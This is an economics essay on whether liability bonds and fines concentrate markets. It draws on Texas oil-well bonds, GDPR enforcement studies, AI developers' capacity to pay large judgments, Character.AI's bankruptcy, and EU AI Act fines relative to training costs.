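Much of the improvement came from companies that stayed in business, so the bonds did more than remove the worst producers. In the earlier version of the paper, Boomhower found that these companies' violations per well fell by about 16%, compared with 19% for the whole industry. These figures are less certain than those on departures because violations were already declining.

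Ordinary liability insurance can make firms careless, but a surety bond leaves the producer with something to lose. If the state claims on the bond, the insurer pays and then tries to recover the money from the producer. The insurer therefore has a reason to check the producer's record before issuing the bond. An AI law that required ordinary liability insurance would not necessarily have the same effect.

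Blowouts fell by 69%, or by 51% when Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison. This is the least convincing result. The fall began when the law passed in June 2001, nine months before producers had to comply. They may have become more careful early to get cheaper premiums, but the bonds covered water pollution, not every cost of a blowout. Boomhower checked the state's other rule changes and found none that seemed likely to explain the fall, but accepts that some other event could have contributed.

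Insurance may also have reduced leaks from underground storage tanks. Boomhower describes a study by Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), who found fewer leaks in seven states after tank owners had to buy private liability insurance. The study used annual totals for whole states, so it could not show whether leaks fell because owners took better care of their tanks or because the worst owners closed. As with other comparisons between states, a state that starts requiring insurance may also be tightening its inspections, which could itself reduce leaks. The study is still useful because it concerns actual liability insurance rather than bonds.

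### Why orphan wells are increasing again

Despite the bonds, the number of orphan wells in Texas was still growing in 2026, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow*. The bonds reduced the rate at which departing companies left wells behind, but the total still grows whenever companies abandon wells faster than the state can plug them.

One reason is that the bonds are too small. In 2001 the Railroad Commission estimated that plugging cost about $2 per foot, the same rate as the bond for a single well. Plugging a well can now cost tens of thousands of dollars, according to Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026). If a well costs $30,000 to plug and its owner goes bankrupt, a $6,600 bond leaves the state to pay the other $23,400.

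Blanket bonds cover even less. Under the 2002 schedule, a producer with 10 wells had to guarantee $2,500 per well, and one with 99 wells only $505. A producer with 200 wells needed a $250,000 bond, about 4% of the $6 million it would cost to plug them all at $30,000 per well. Such a company may look safe while oil prices are high but leave a large bill if prices collapse. Bloomberg Law's *Bankruptcies Fueling Environmental Crisis at Abandoned Oil Wells* (2021) counted more than 260 American oil producers that had filed for bankruptcy over six years of low prices and the pandemic.

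The Railroad Commission can't raise the bonds itself, because a statute sets the amounts. The state legislature would have to change the law, and its next session begins in January 2027. Flat maximum fines have the same problem. California's $1 million penalty for AI developers will lose value as prices rise and the industry grows, unless legislators keep updating it.

Producers can also put off plugging for years. Landowners and campaigners told Insurance Journal that companies keep wells producing tiny amounts to avoid the cost. A bond does little to prevent this, because the insurer pays only if the producer fails to meet its duties, and a well doesn't have to be plugged while it is still producing. At an interest rate of 5%, delaying a $30,000 job saves about $1,500 a year, while the premium on a $6,600 bond at 2% is $132. The producer therefore gains from waiting even if the well earns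 nothing, as long as running it costs less than the difference of about $1,370 a year. By the time the well stops producing, the company may have no money left to plug it. In 2025 Texas legislators considered a bill to prevent more orphan wells (Texas Public Radio, *Texas bill aims to prevent more orphan wells that spew methane*, 2025).

Other states are also short of cleanup money. An analysis in ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry’s Slow Death* covered 15 states that account for nearly all American oil and gas production. Cleaning up their wells would cost the government a projected $151.3 billion if the job fell to it, and the money set aside covers less than 2% of that. When Boomhower wrote in 2015, Texas's bonds were among the highest of any major oil state, and the minimum bond on federal land had not risen since 1960, even for inflation.

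A low bond can still drive out the worst producers, because insurers will charge them more or refuse to cover them. The Texas bonds did this in 2002 even though they were tiny compared with the cost of a major accident. But the insurer's loss is limited to the bond, so it has little reason to consider or charge for harm beyond that amount. Low required sums may therefore improve the conduct of small firms while leaving the public to pay for most of the damage.

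### How similar is AI?

Several features of these industries helped the rules work and made their results measurable. An inspector can see whether a well has cement in it, and chemical plants have to report their emissions in pounds. Insurers and courts can usually find out which company was responsible. For some AI harms, such as a hiring program that rejects qualified applicants, an investigator could count the victims and identify the developer. But it would be far harder to attribute a cyberattack to a model if the attackers had also used several other tools.

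Insurers also need to know how often harm occurs. Texas producers committed hundreds of violations a year and left orphan wells every month, so an insurer could compare one company's record with many others. Blowouts were rarer, and the evidence that bonds prevented them is weaker. A catastrophe caused by an AI model would be rarer still, and insurers would have no long record of similar accidents to base premiums on.

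The number of firms also matters. More than 5,300 companies produced oil or gas in Texas throughout 2001, so researchers could detect the departure of an extra 6% of them, and many buyers remained for their leases. If one of five frontier AI developers closed, nobody could tell from the numbers alone whether an insurance requirement was the cause. The closure would also reduce competition much more than losing one in twenty oil producers.

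Finally, one company's oil is much the same as another's, and a new owner can take over a well without changing the risk much, so Texas could lose hundreds of producers with little harm to its customers. A frontier-adjacent AI developer may offer something its competitors don't, such as a model that works well in a minority language. If a larger company bought the model and released it to many more users, the new owner would be better able to pay for an accident, but the accident might also be larger.

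## Did European data protection law concentrate markets, and were its fines the cause?

The GDPR threatens firms with fines that can grow with their turnover, whereas Texas made oil producers guarantee a fixed sum in advance. After the GDPR took effect in May 2018, websites dropped many of their smaller technology suppliers but mostly kept Google, so the market for website technology became more concentrated. Most of that effect faded within seven months. Researchers also found fewer new apps and fewer investments in European start-ups. Fear of fines probably played some part, but nobody has separated its effect from that of the law's other costs.

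### The fines regulators have imposed

Before the GDPR, maximum fines under national laws ranged from €12,000 to €600,000 (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022, *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*). The GDPR raised the maximum to €4 billion for a group with a turnover of €100 billion, more than 6,600 times the highest old maximum. For a firm with a turnover of €10 million, the new maximum was a flat €20 million, 33 times the highest old maximum and twice the firm's annual sales.

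By January 2026, European regulators had imposed €7.1 billion in fines, including about €1.2 billion in the latest year, according to DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026). The three largest, which make up 35% of the total, were €1.2 billion for Meta in 2023, €746 million for Amazon in 2021 and €530 million for TikTok in 2025. Nine of the ten largest fines went to big technology companies. Ireland's regulator imposed eight of the ten. It is responsible for many of these companies because their main European offices are in Ireland.

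Even these fines were well below the legal maximum of 4% of annual revenue. Meta's was about 1.1% of its 2022 revenue of $117 billion, and Amazon's was about 0.2% of its 2020 revenue of $386 billion.

Small firms have received much smaller fines. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,730 published fines worth more than €3 billion. The average was therefore at least €1.7 million, but a quarter of the fines were below €2,000 and went to small businesses. One restaurant had to pay €75, although its maximum fine was at least €10 million. If the restaurant's annual sales were €500,000, it was fined 0.015% of them, a far smaller share than Meta was.

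The record of fines is incomplete because some regulators keep theirs confidential. Courts have overturned other fines, and the French total may include fines under separate privacy rules. TikTok was still appealing against its fine in January 2026, according to RTÉ's *Ireland remains Europe's top data enforcer with €4bn total fines*, but a Luxembourg court had dismissed Amazon's appeal in March 2025.

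A small firm that knew this record would have little reason to expect a ruinous fine. But when firms had to decide how to respond in May 2018, there was no record yet, and they knew only the maximum fine.

### Websites dropped small suppliers and kept Google

Websites use outside vendors to sell advertising, count visitors and host videos. Many of these vendors receive data that identify the visitor, which makes them a legal risk to the website under the GDPR. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, followed more than 27,000 popular websites through 2018, using a connection that appeared to come from France. The average site had 14.5 vendors before the law took effect and about two fewer a week after. Three quarters of that drop came within two days of the law taking effect.

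They measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which squares each vendor's percentage share and adds the squares. Ten equal vendors give an index of 1,000, and a monopoly gives 10,000. Here a vendor's share is its share of all the links between websites and vendors, not of sales.

The index rose by 17% in the first week. Google's share of the links rose from 28.8% to 31.9%, although Google lost customers too. For every 100 links before the law took effect, Google's count fell from about 29 to 27 within a week, while everyone else's fell from 71 to 58. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competing one, and dropped only one of them, kept Google's in 98.9% of cases. Excluding Google and Facebook, the market became slightly less concentrated.

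The table shows how far these changes had faded after 27 weeks, for all vendors and for the four largest types.

| Type of vendor | Vendors per site, 1 week | Vendors per site, 27 weeks | Concentration, 1 week | Concentration, 27 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | −14.4% | +0.3% | +17.3% | +0.6% |
| Advertising | −24.1% | −6.3% | +25.3% | +6.3% |
| Hosting | −9.7% | +5.0% | +2.3% | −1.5% |
| Audience measurement | −10.9% | −1.6% | +5.8% | −0.2% |
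| Social media | −11.5% | −3.2% | +3.8% | −3.6% |

Only advertising, the type of vendor that regulators criticised most, was still clearly more concentrated at the end of the year. The long-run figures are less reliable than the short-run ones, because websites had been adding vendors for years and would probably have kept doing so without the law. Only a third of the links between websites and vendors that broke in the first week had returned by December. Most of the recovery came from websites taking on vendors they had not used before.

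Peukert and colleagues found a much smaller effect. They followed more than 110,000 websites from May 2017 to November 2018, and estimated that concentration rose by 1.7% and Google's overall share by 0.3 percentage points, from 29.7%. Google gained 1.4 points in analytics and 0.4 in advertising, but lost 1.1 in video and audio players. Their data came from servers in California, so they mostly recorded what American visitors would encounter. They also averaged over six months instead of looking at the first week. The concentration percentages are hard to compare as well, because Johnson and colleagues' index counted Google's services as separate vendors and Peukert and colleagues combined them. Both teams agree that the market shrank and that Google lost less than its competitors.

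### Fewer apps and fewer investments

The effect on apps was larger. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It concluded that the law drove out about a third of available apps and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. The number of new apps that became successful also fell by more than 40%, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations*, so the law also kept out some apps that people would have used. Using a model of the app market, Janßen and colleagues estimated that consumers would lose about a third of their surplus in the long run, before counting any benefit from better privacy.

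Fewer new apps should mean less competition for established ones, though a count of apps doesn't measure changes in market share. Fear of fines is a plausible reason for some of the removals. A student who gives away an app has no turnover, but could in principle be fined up to the flat maximum of €20 million. The student also has to let users see, correct and delete their data, which takes programming time. Removing the app avoids both problems, so we can't tell from the number of removals which mattered more.

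Investment in young companies fell as well. In *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2021), Jia, Jin and Wagman compared venture capital deals in the EU with those elsewhere from January 2014 to April 2019. Monthly deals in the EU fell by 26.1% relative to the United States, and by about 31% for companies that relied heavily on data, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). The effect was strongest in the first six months.

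Comparing the EU with the United States may exaggerate the fall. If an investor moves a deal from Berlin to Boston, the EU total goes down by one and the American total goes up by one, so the gap grows by two. However, Jia, Jin and Wagman found similar results when they compared the EU with the rest of the world.

The timing of the decline in investment does not fit well with an explanation based on fines. Legislators settled the maximum fines in April 2016, and a start-up that raised money in 2017 would be subject to them from May 2018, so investors worried about the maximum had reason to react at once. Deals in companies that sell to consumers fell somewhat after 2016, but most of the decline came after May 2018. By then the large platforms had announced their own data rules for the developers who depended on them, and start-ups were finding out how unclear their duties under the law were.

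A newer paper by three of the same economists and another colleague, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), found that EU deals led by American investors fell by 20.6%. Deals led by EU investors fell by 13.0%, but this estimate was not statistically significant. American investors also became more likely to join deals led by European investors. A start-up faces the same maximum fine whoever owns its shares, so the fine alone can't explain why Americans pulled back further. A better explanation is that investors had to judge whether each start-up complied with a vague new law, which is harder from another continent.

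### How much of this was fear of fines?

Several other features of the GDPR could have produced the same results, most obviously the cost of complying. Firms have to keep records of how they use personal data, secure the data, answer requests from individuals and in many cases appoint a data protection officer. Demirer and colleagues cite survey estimates ranging from $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses to $70 million for the largest firms, though the figures depend heavily on which firms replied.

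Demirer and colleagues, one of whom works at Microsoft, have better evidence from the records of a large cloud-computing provider. They compared about 37,000 firms that operated only in the EU or only in the United States. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the EU firms stored 26% less data and used 15% less computing than they would have if they had followed the American trend. In a February 2026 revision, they estimate that the law raised the cost of using data by 22% on average, and by less for larger firms. Data are a small part of most firms' spending, so total production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6%.

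That still adds up to €18.1 billion a year across the industries studied, about 15 times the fines regulators imposed in the latest year. The estimate covers everything that makes an extra unit of data more expensive, including the expected penalty for a data breach, so it doesn't separate fines from the cost of compliance. But if firms expected to pay roughly what regulators have charged, fines would account for less than 7% of the total. The estimate also leaves out fixed costs, such as the data protection officer's salary, which are a heavier burden for a small firm.

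Another theory is that well-known companies find it easier to get people's consent. Johnson and colleagues tested this by comparing websites with and without a tool for requesting consent. The concentration index rose by 25 points in both groups, so consent was not the main reason. Few websites showed visitors a list of vendors in any case.

That leaves the website owners' own choices. Under the GDPR, a website owner can be responsible for a vendor's violations. The owner of a news site may not know how a small foreign advertising firm handles data, and so may prefer to deal with Google. Fear of fines can be one reason for this caution, along with compensation claims, bad publicity and the effort of checking each vendor. Compensation claims now look like the weakest of these reasons, at least when the claim is for distress. DLA Piper reports that Ireland's Supreme Court said in 2025 that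 awards for distress would be "very, very modest", but website owners could not have known that in 2018.

Researchers have looked for effects of the fines themselves in three ways. One uses the fact that the percentage applies to worldwide turnover. Suppose two websites each have a turnover of €1 billion, of which one earns €50 million in the EU and the other €900 million. The maximum fine for either is €40 million, which is 80% of the first site's EU sales but only 4.4% of the second's, so the first has more reason to be careful. Consistent with this, Johnson and colleagues found that sites with a small share of EU visitors cut about twice as many vendors as sites with a large share. Sites with no EU visitors, to which the law didn't apply, cut fewer vendors than sites with a few.

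This is consistent with a fear of fines, which the researchers offer as a conjecture. But a site with few European visitors also loses little money by switching off European advertising, so it might do so because properly checking 14 vendors isn't worth the trouble for 5% of its audience.

The closest anyone has come to isolating the effect of the fear of punishment is another comparison, between websites facing strict and lenient national regulators. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg's 2020 draft of *Privacy & market concentration* ranked regulators by their reputation for strictness, using a 2008 survey of 4,835 people responsible for data at European firms. Germany and Sweden ranked strictest, and Bulgaria and Greece most lenient. Among websites with mostly EU visitors, those facing lenient regulators were back to their old number of vendors by July 2018, while those facing strict ones took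 until the end of the year.

However, sites under strict regulators made slightly smaller cuts in the first week, perhaps because they had prepared earlier. Fear of fines should have led to larger cuts. In the 2022 version, which controls for searches for information about the GDPR, strictness no longer had a clear effect on its own, although it still mattered in combination with those searches. The researchers now call both measures "flawed proxies" for what website owners expected. A survey from 2008 is weak evidence of how regulators would enforce a law passed eight years later. Strict regulators can also issue orders and demand documents, so even a clear difference would not have been due to fines alone.

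The 2020 draft also contains a mathematical model that can be used to check whether the fear of fines was large enough. If α is the website's perceived chance of being fined and φ is the share of revenue it spends on the goods it sells, the website keeps

(1 − φ − 0.04α) × revenue − payments to vendors.

The fine therefore works like a small tax on revenue, and a website drops the vendors that were barely worth using before. A site funded by advertising has no goods to pay for, so φ is zero. The model's formula implies that such a site would drop only about 4% of its vendors, even if it were certain of a 4% fine. The average site dropped 14%, and sites with many advertisements made the deepest cuts. The modelled effect of the fine is too small to explain this. Most likely, website owners believed that using fewer vendors would make a fine less likely, which the model leaves out, or they were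 avoiding other costs.

Later changes in enforcement provide a third kind of evidence. Regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until December 2020, when France's regulator fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million over cookies, the small files that let vendors recognise a visitor. Vendor numbers had recovered during the long period without fines. They fell again, and concentration rose again, when the industry revised its consent standard in autumn 2020 and when a French enforcement deadline passed in spring 2021. This pattern suggests that enforcement mattered, but each event also brought new compliance work, so it is still hard to separate the effects of enforcement from those of compliance.

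Websites outside the EU with audiences outside the EU could not be fined, but Peukert and colleagues found that they still cut their number of outside vendors by about 2%, compared with about 8% for EU sites with EU audiences. Some owners may have been unsure whether the law covered them, and others may have run one version of their site for everyone.

The evidence suggests that the prospect of enforcement caused part of the sudden drop in websites' use of vendors in May 2018. Firms had two years to prepare, and a cost that built up gradually would not explain why so many acted within two days of the deadline. There is much less reason to blame the turnover-based maximum. Websites decided which vendors to drop, and a website's maximum fine was the same whether it kept a large vendor or a small one. A flat maximum high enough to worry websites would probably have had the same effect. None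 of these studies compares flat and turnover-based maximums, because every firm came under the same schedule of fines on the same day.

### Were the privacy gains worth it?

Concentration may be acceptable if the law stopped practices that people objected to. Some of the privacy gains outlasted the concentration. Peukert and colleagues found a sustained fall in the use of other companies' cookies, even though the total number of outside vendors soon began growing again. Vendors that openly collected personal data lost about 6% of their websites relative to vendors that didn't. Privacy policies became more informative, and apps became less intrusive. The 26% fall in stored data also leaves less for hackers to steal.

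In Texas, the more concentrated oil industry was also cleaner, but the evidence that concentration came with better conduct is weaker for European data protection law. Websites seem to have kept the largest vendors because they were familiar or had better products, and Google's later fines suggest that size was a poor guide to good conduct. Concentration rose by 19% among vendors that probably used personal data and by only 6% among the rest. People's data therefore went to fewer companies, but Google received a larger share of what remained. Many websites also kept placing cookies before visitors had consented.

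Whether the law's gains outweigh its losses depends on how much people value privacy, and economists have no agreed way to measure that. The estimated loss to app users and the €18.1 billion in extra costs both leave out the law's benefits, so they can't show by themselves that it was a mistake.

### Would AI developers see the same effects?

The finding about website owners' behaviour is the most useful one for AI. Like a website owner, a hospital or bank that builds a product on someone else's model has to trust a supplier it can't fully inspect. If it fears a penalty of its own, it may choose a famous developer over a frontier-adjacent one whose model is just as good. The smaller developer would then lose customers without being fined. A lower maximum fine for small developers would not help, because the customer is worried about its own penalty.

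The effect could be stronger in AI than on the web. A website with 14 vendors could drop two and carry on, so even Google lost business. A company whose product depends on a single model has to replace any model it drops, so if it leaves a small developer, another developer, often one of the leaders, gains a customer. On the other hand, a bank choosing a model for a major product is more likely to test several options than a website owner deciding in two days which advertising firms to drop.

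The venture capital results are relevant to European AI start-ups that need American money, because they suggest that unclear duties can discourage distant investors before any regulator has imposed a fine. Clear guidance might therefore help these start-ups more than a lower maximum fine would. The evidence on apps is less relevant to a laboratory that spends hundreds of millions on a model, though it may apply to hobbyists who modify open-weight models and earn nothing from them.

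None of this research measures the kind of safety that matters for advanced AI. The GDPR deals mostly with routine practices that affect many people slightly, and researchers could observe those practices by visiting websites. A fall in the number of cookies does not show whether a developer would spend more on preventing a rare disaster.

The AI Act may eventually allow a better test of fines, because similar companies on either side of the SME limits face the same bans but very different maximum fines. Economists could compare AI companies just below the 250-employee limit with those just above it to see whether the larger ones withdraw products, lose investors or do more testing. They would have to account for any other help the smaller firms receive, and for companies that stop hiring at 249 employees to stay under the limit.

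## Which AI developers could pay, and does the fine matter beside the cost of training?

In 2025 Trout asked which AI developers could survive a sudden liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers might cover for one company. The largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, are in the low billions, and some companies hold several. The $20 billion figure is not an estimate of how much harm a model could do, so a developer that could survive that liability could still be unable to pay for a worse disaster.

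Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily have paid, since each had net assets and annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Small laboratories such as Imbue, Mistral and Cohere would probably have gone bankrupt. It was unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic could have paid, because they would have had to ask investors for the money, and investors might have refused. Trout thought xAI was more likely to be able to pay, partly because Elon Musk backed it. But limited liability protects an owner's personal wealth, so victims would normally have received Musk's money only if he chose to put it into the company.

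Anthropic could now pay a $20 billion judgment with about a tenth of its cash and short-term investments. Its October 2026 filing to go public showed $122 billion of these, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), though *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives $131 billion. In November it raised another $79 billion before fees by selling about 956 million new shares at $83 each, based on figures in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (Ortutay, 2026).

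OpenAI could very probably pay too. *OpenAI去年烧钱340亿美元，预计净亏损385亿，亏损额同比扩大近8倍* (赵, 2026), a Chinese report on accounts that the Financial Times obtained, puts its assets at just over $50 billion at the end of 2025, nearly half of them cash. OpenAI then raised another $122 billion. But it had operating losses of $10.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $10.9 billion in the third, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). A $20 billion judgment would therefore cost it about as much as it lost in those six months. Investors might be less willing to cover such losses after a disaster than they were in November, when OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026).

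xAI now belongs to SpaceX, which raised about $75 billion when it went public in June and was worth about $1.9 trillion in November, according to Ortutay. The parent could pay $20 billion, but if the AI business is in a separate subsidiary, victims might have a claim only on what that subsidiary owns.

The result for the small laboratories has probably not changed. Even if Mistral's and Cohere's revenues have grown tenfold since mid-2025, a $20 billion judgment would equal at least twenty years of either company's sales.

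Trout predicted that AI start-ups would end up either very judgment-proof or not at all, and Anthropic shows how fast a developer's ability to pay can change. In mid-2025 it had annualised revenue of about $2 billion and a valuation of about $60 billion. It earned $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and investors valued it at $1.5 trillion that November. A regulator that checked developers' finances every two years could have missed this change.

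### What creditors could seize

Apart from cash, the two companies own little that a court could sell. Anthropic's capital spending was only $482 million in the first half of 2026, according to Tully, although computing cost it $5.6 billion in the second quarter. OpenAI's was $46 million a quarter, according to *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026). Both rent most of their computing power, so other companies own most of the chips they use.

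Under a deal reported by the investor newsletter Augment Pulse, a separate company borrows about $36 billion, buys Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. If Anthropic failed, those chips would go to the lenders rather than to accident victims. Borrowing against taxi licences had much the same effect for the New York owners. But Anthropic has ordinary business reasons to lease chips, and nothing suggests that it does so to avoid liability.

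Victims might also have to share Anthropic's cash with its suppliers. The company has signed seven computing contracts worth $630 billion and can't cancel about 70% of that, or $441 billion, according to Tully. Ortutay puts its total commitments at $900 billion, including $70 billion over the next 12 months. A $20 billion judgment would not bankrupt the company by itself, but a disaster might also drive away its customers. If the suppliers then claimed the full $441 billion against $200 billion of cash, and ranked equally with the victims, everyone would get about 43 cents on the dollar, and the victims would recover $8.7 billion of their $20 billion. In practice the victims would recover more, because suppliers could rent the computing power to someone else and claim less.

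Insurance would not cover much of the difference after a catastrophe. Anthropic warns in its IPO filing that the losses from one could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Its insurance did not fully cover even a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

Frontier-adjacent developers have less cash, and their other assets can disappear quickly. Trout notes that non-compete clauses are void in California, so researchers can leave a troubled lab for a competitor. A model also loses much of its sale value once other people have copies. The table compares the four types of frontier-adjacent developer, using imaginary firms from earlier examples and Trout's 2025 figure for Cohere.

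| Developer | Annual turnover | What creditors could seize | What remains if staff leave and others have the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with €2bn in the bank | €5m | Mostly cash | Any cash it has not yet spent |
| Modifier with assets of €4m | €10m | Some cash and customer contracts | Less than €4m |
| Hobbyist who publishes open weights | None | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| Mid-sized developer such as Cohere | About $100m | Cash, customer contracts and models | Cash and any customers who stay |

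None of these developers could pay $20 billion. The laboratory could pay about a tenth of that, far more than the modifier could, although the laboratory's turnover is half the modifier's. But the laboratory plans to spend that money. If it spends €1 billion a year on computing, it will have nothing left after two years, which may be before a court has decided the first lawsuit.

### The bankruptcy of Character.AI

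Character.AI runs a platform where people talk to chatbots that play characters, and investors once valued the company at over $1 billion. Several families sued it, claiming their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the platform, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The company settled multiple lawsuits earlier in 2026, according to Harrison Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026). It filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October.

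In a court application quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), Character.AI blamed its shortage of cash partly on the expense of running the business, and partly on possible lawsuits and its dealings with regulators. The company put no amount on the liability, and the filings don't show that lawsuits bankrupted it. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* mentions only high development costs.

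The auction showed how little of a company's valuation creditors can recover. The winning bidder offered over $32 million for the platform, including its brand, apps and AI models, according to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). That is about 3% of $1 billion. Only $24.7 million of the offer was cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney offered another $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims the company held. Both sales needed court approval at a hearing scheduled for 3 and 4 December.

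Google paid Character.AI a licence fee of $2.7 billion in 2024, in a deal that also took the company's founders to Google. Two years later, Character.AI's bankruptcy filing estimated both its assets and its liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million, according to AiSeek's *Character.AI Enters Bankruptcy Sale Process, Proposes to Sell Some Assets to Disney* (2026). Its estimated assets were therefore less than 4% of Google's payment.

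How much injured users recover will depend on who gets paid before them. Lenders with collateral and the costs of the bankruptcy usually come first, and people with unsecured claims, such as victims, share what is left. If Disney pays in cash, the two sales will raise $44.7 million. Suppose $10 million of that goes to higher-ranking creditors and the remaining claims total $75 million. Each claimant would then get about 46 cents on the dollar. If a court also awarded $200 million to injured families, everyone's share would fall to about 13 cents. Insurance or a richer defendant might add something. Families had also sued Google, which settled alongside Character.AI.

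Victims probably can't pursue the platform's new owner for the rest. The company asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims as far as the law allows, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The new owner can therefore keep offering the same models to users, while the old debts stay with a company that no longer has a business. The old shareholders are paid after every creditor and will probably lose most or all of their investment. Bankruptcy therefore still gives owners a reason to avoid accidents, but no reason to care whether an accident costs $200 million or $2 billion.

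Some of the assets may not be saleable. The company offered its models, its training data and its users' private conversations (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*). Jones wants the court to pause the sale until it knows whether the company had a legal right to collect the data. The attorneys general of 42 states also tried to block the sale, and they say that 2.1 million of the accounts belong to minors. If the attorneys general succeed, the users' privacy will be better protected, but there will be less money for the families who sued. The company says that its 163 million users are not creditors (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors*), so they would get nothing from a sale.

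### Developers out of reach

A developer that can afford a fine may still avoid paying it if its money is abroad. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, €30.5 million. Clearview replied that it had no place of business in the EU and called the decision unenforceable. American state laws for enforcing foreign judgments generally exclude fines but often cover damages, so European victims may have a better chance of collecting from an American developer than a European regulator does.

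The regulator has more power over a developer with European customers, because it can try to seize the money those customers owe the developer or order the developer to take its model off the market. The AI Act also requires most foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU, who has to answer the authorities' questions but doesn't have to hold money to pay a fine.

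Open-weight models are harder to control because nobody can recall the copies if a regulator learns after publication that the developer skipped a required test. A fine can prevent the harm only if the developer fears it before publishing. That requires the developer to have money to lose and to expect to still have it when the regulator acts, which may be years later.

Leaving the European market doesn't cancel a fine for past breaches. A large group with other business in Europe would still have to pay it, but a small foreign developer with no other European assets might be able to leave without paying.

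Leaving the EU just to avoid the risk of a fine rarely makes sense for a larger firm. A developer with a turnover of €1 billion that makes 20% of its sales in the EU, at a profit margin of 10%, earns €20 million a year there. Its maximum fine under Article 101 is €30 million, so leaving would save money only if it expected to be fined that much in more than two years out of three.

The flat sum changes the calculation for small firms. A developer with a turnover of €2 million that makes half its sales in the EU, at the same margin, earns €100,000 a year there. A one-in-fifty chance of a €15 million fine would cost it €300,000 a year on average, so it should leave the EU market. But if it has only €1 million in assets, it can't lose more than that, so its expected loss falls to €20,000 a year and it stays.

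### Fines and the cost of training from scratch

Fines can explain why a few companies dominate advanced AI only if they are significant compared with the cost of computing. For OpenAI, they are barely significant. Its turnover was $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026), so its maximum fine under Article 101 in 2026 is $392 million. OpenAI spent $19.2 billion on research and development in 2025, including $10.6 billion paid to Microsoft, which 赵 reports was probably mostly for training. The maximum fine equals about two weeks of those payments. If the chance of receiving that fine is one in fifty, the expected penalty is $7.8 million, or about six and a half hours of payments.

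Anthropic's figures are similar. It had $33.1 billion in revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and a fine of 3% of that would be about $1 billion. Its computing commitments for the next 12 months alone are $70 billion, so the fine would equal about five days' worth.

The fine is larger relative to the cost of training for a smaller developer, because of the flat sum. A developer with a turnover of €100 million that wanted to spend €300 million on training a near-frontier model would face a maximum fine of €15 million, or 5% of the training budget. If cautious investors wanted it to keep the full fine in reserve, it would have to raise €315 million. A few developers that could only just raise €300 million might then give up, but there must be many more that could never have raised even that much.

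Fines can therefore add slightly to the largest developers' advantage, but they can't be the main reason so few firms train advanced models from scratch. If the smaller developer's maximum fine were 3% of its turnover, it would be €3 million, or 1% of its €300 million training budget. The developer would still need that budget if the fine were abolished.

Damages can be much larger than fines. A 1% chance of a $20 billion judgment would cost OpenAI $200 million on average, about 25 times its expected fine. The same risk would cost a developer with €300 million in assets only €3 million, because it can't lose more than it has. So heavy liability costs the leaders far more than it costs small competitors. It may push dangerous projects towards small firms, but it is unlikely to drive them out.

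### Fines and the cost of modifying a model

A fine could matter far more to a firm that modifies an existing model, because modifying one can cost very little. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million might spend €200,000 on computing to fine-tune an open-weight model, then sell a product based on it. The fine it could face depends on how the law classifies its work.

| Legal position | Maximum fine | As a multiple of its computing cost | Expected penalty at one-in-fifty odds |
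|---|---|---|---|
| Product builder, Article 99(4) | €60,000 | 0.3 | €1,200 |
| Model provider, Article 101 | €15m | 75 | €300,000 |

The start-up can almost ignore the fine as a product builder, but as a model provider it faces a nominal expected penalty larger than its whole computing bill. With only €1 million in assets, however, its expected loss would be at most €20,000, a tenth of that bill.

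Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally counts as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original cost €300 million to train, the start-up would have to spend roughly €100 million on computing before Article 101 applied, and the maximum fine would then equal 15% of that spending. Companies that cheaply adapt near-frontier models therefore mostly avoid the flat sum.

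A start-up that adapts a small model may still face the fine. If the original model cost €300,000 to train and the start-up spends €200,000 adapting it, that is well above a third of the original cost, and the start-up's maximum fine is €15 million. This flat sum is therefore largest, relative to cost, for some of the least capable models.

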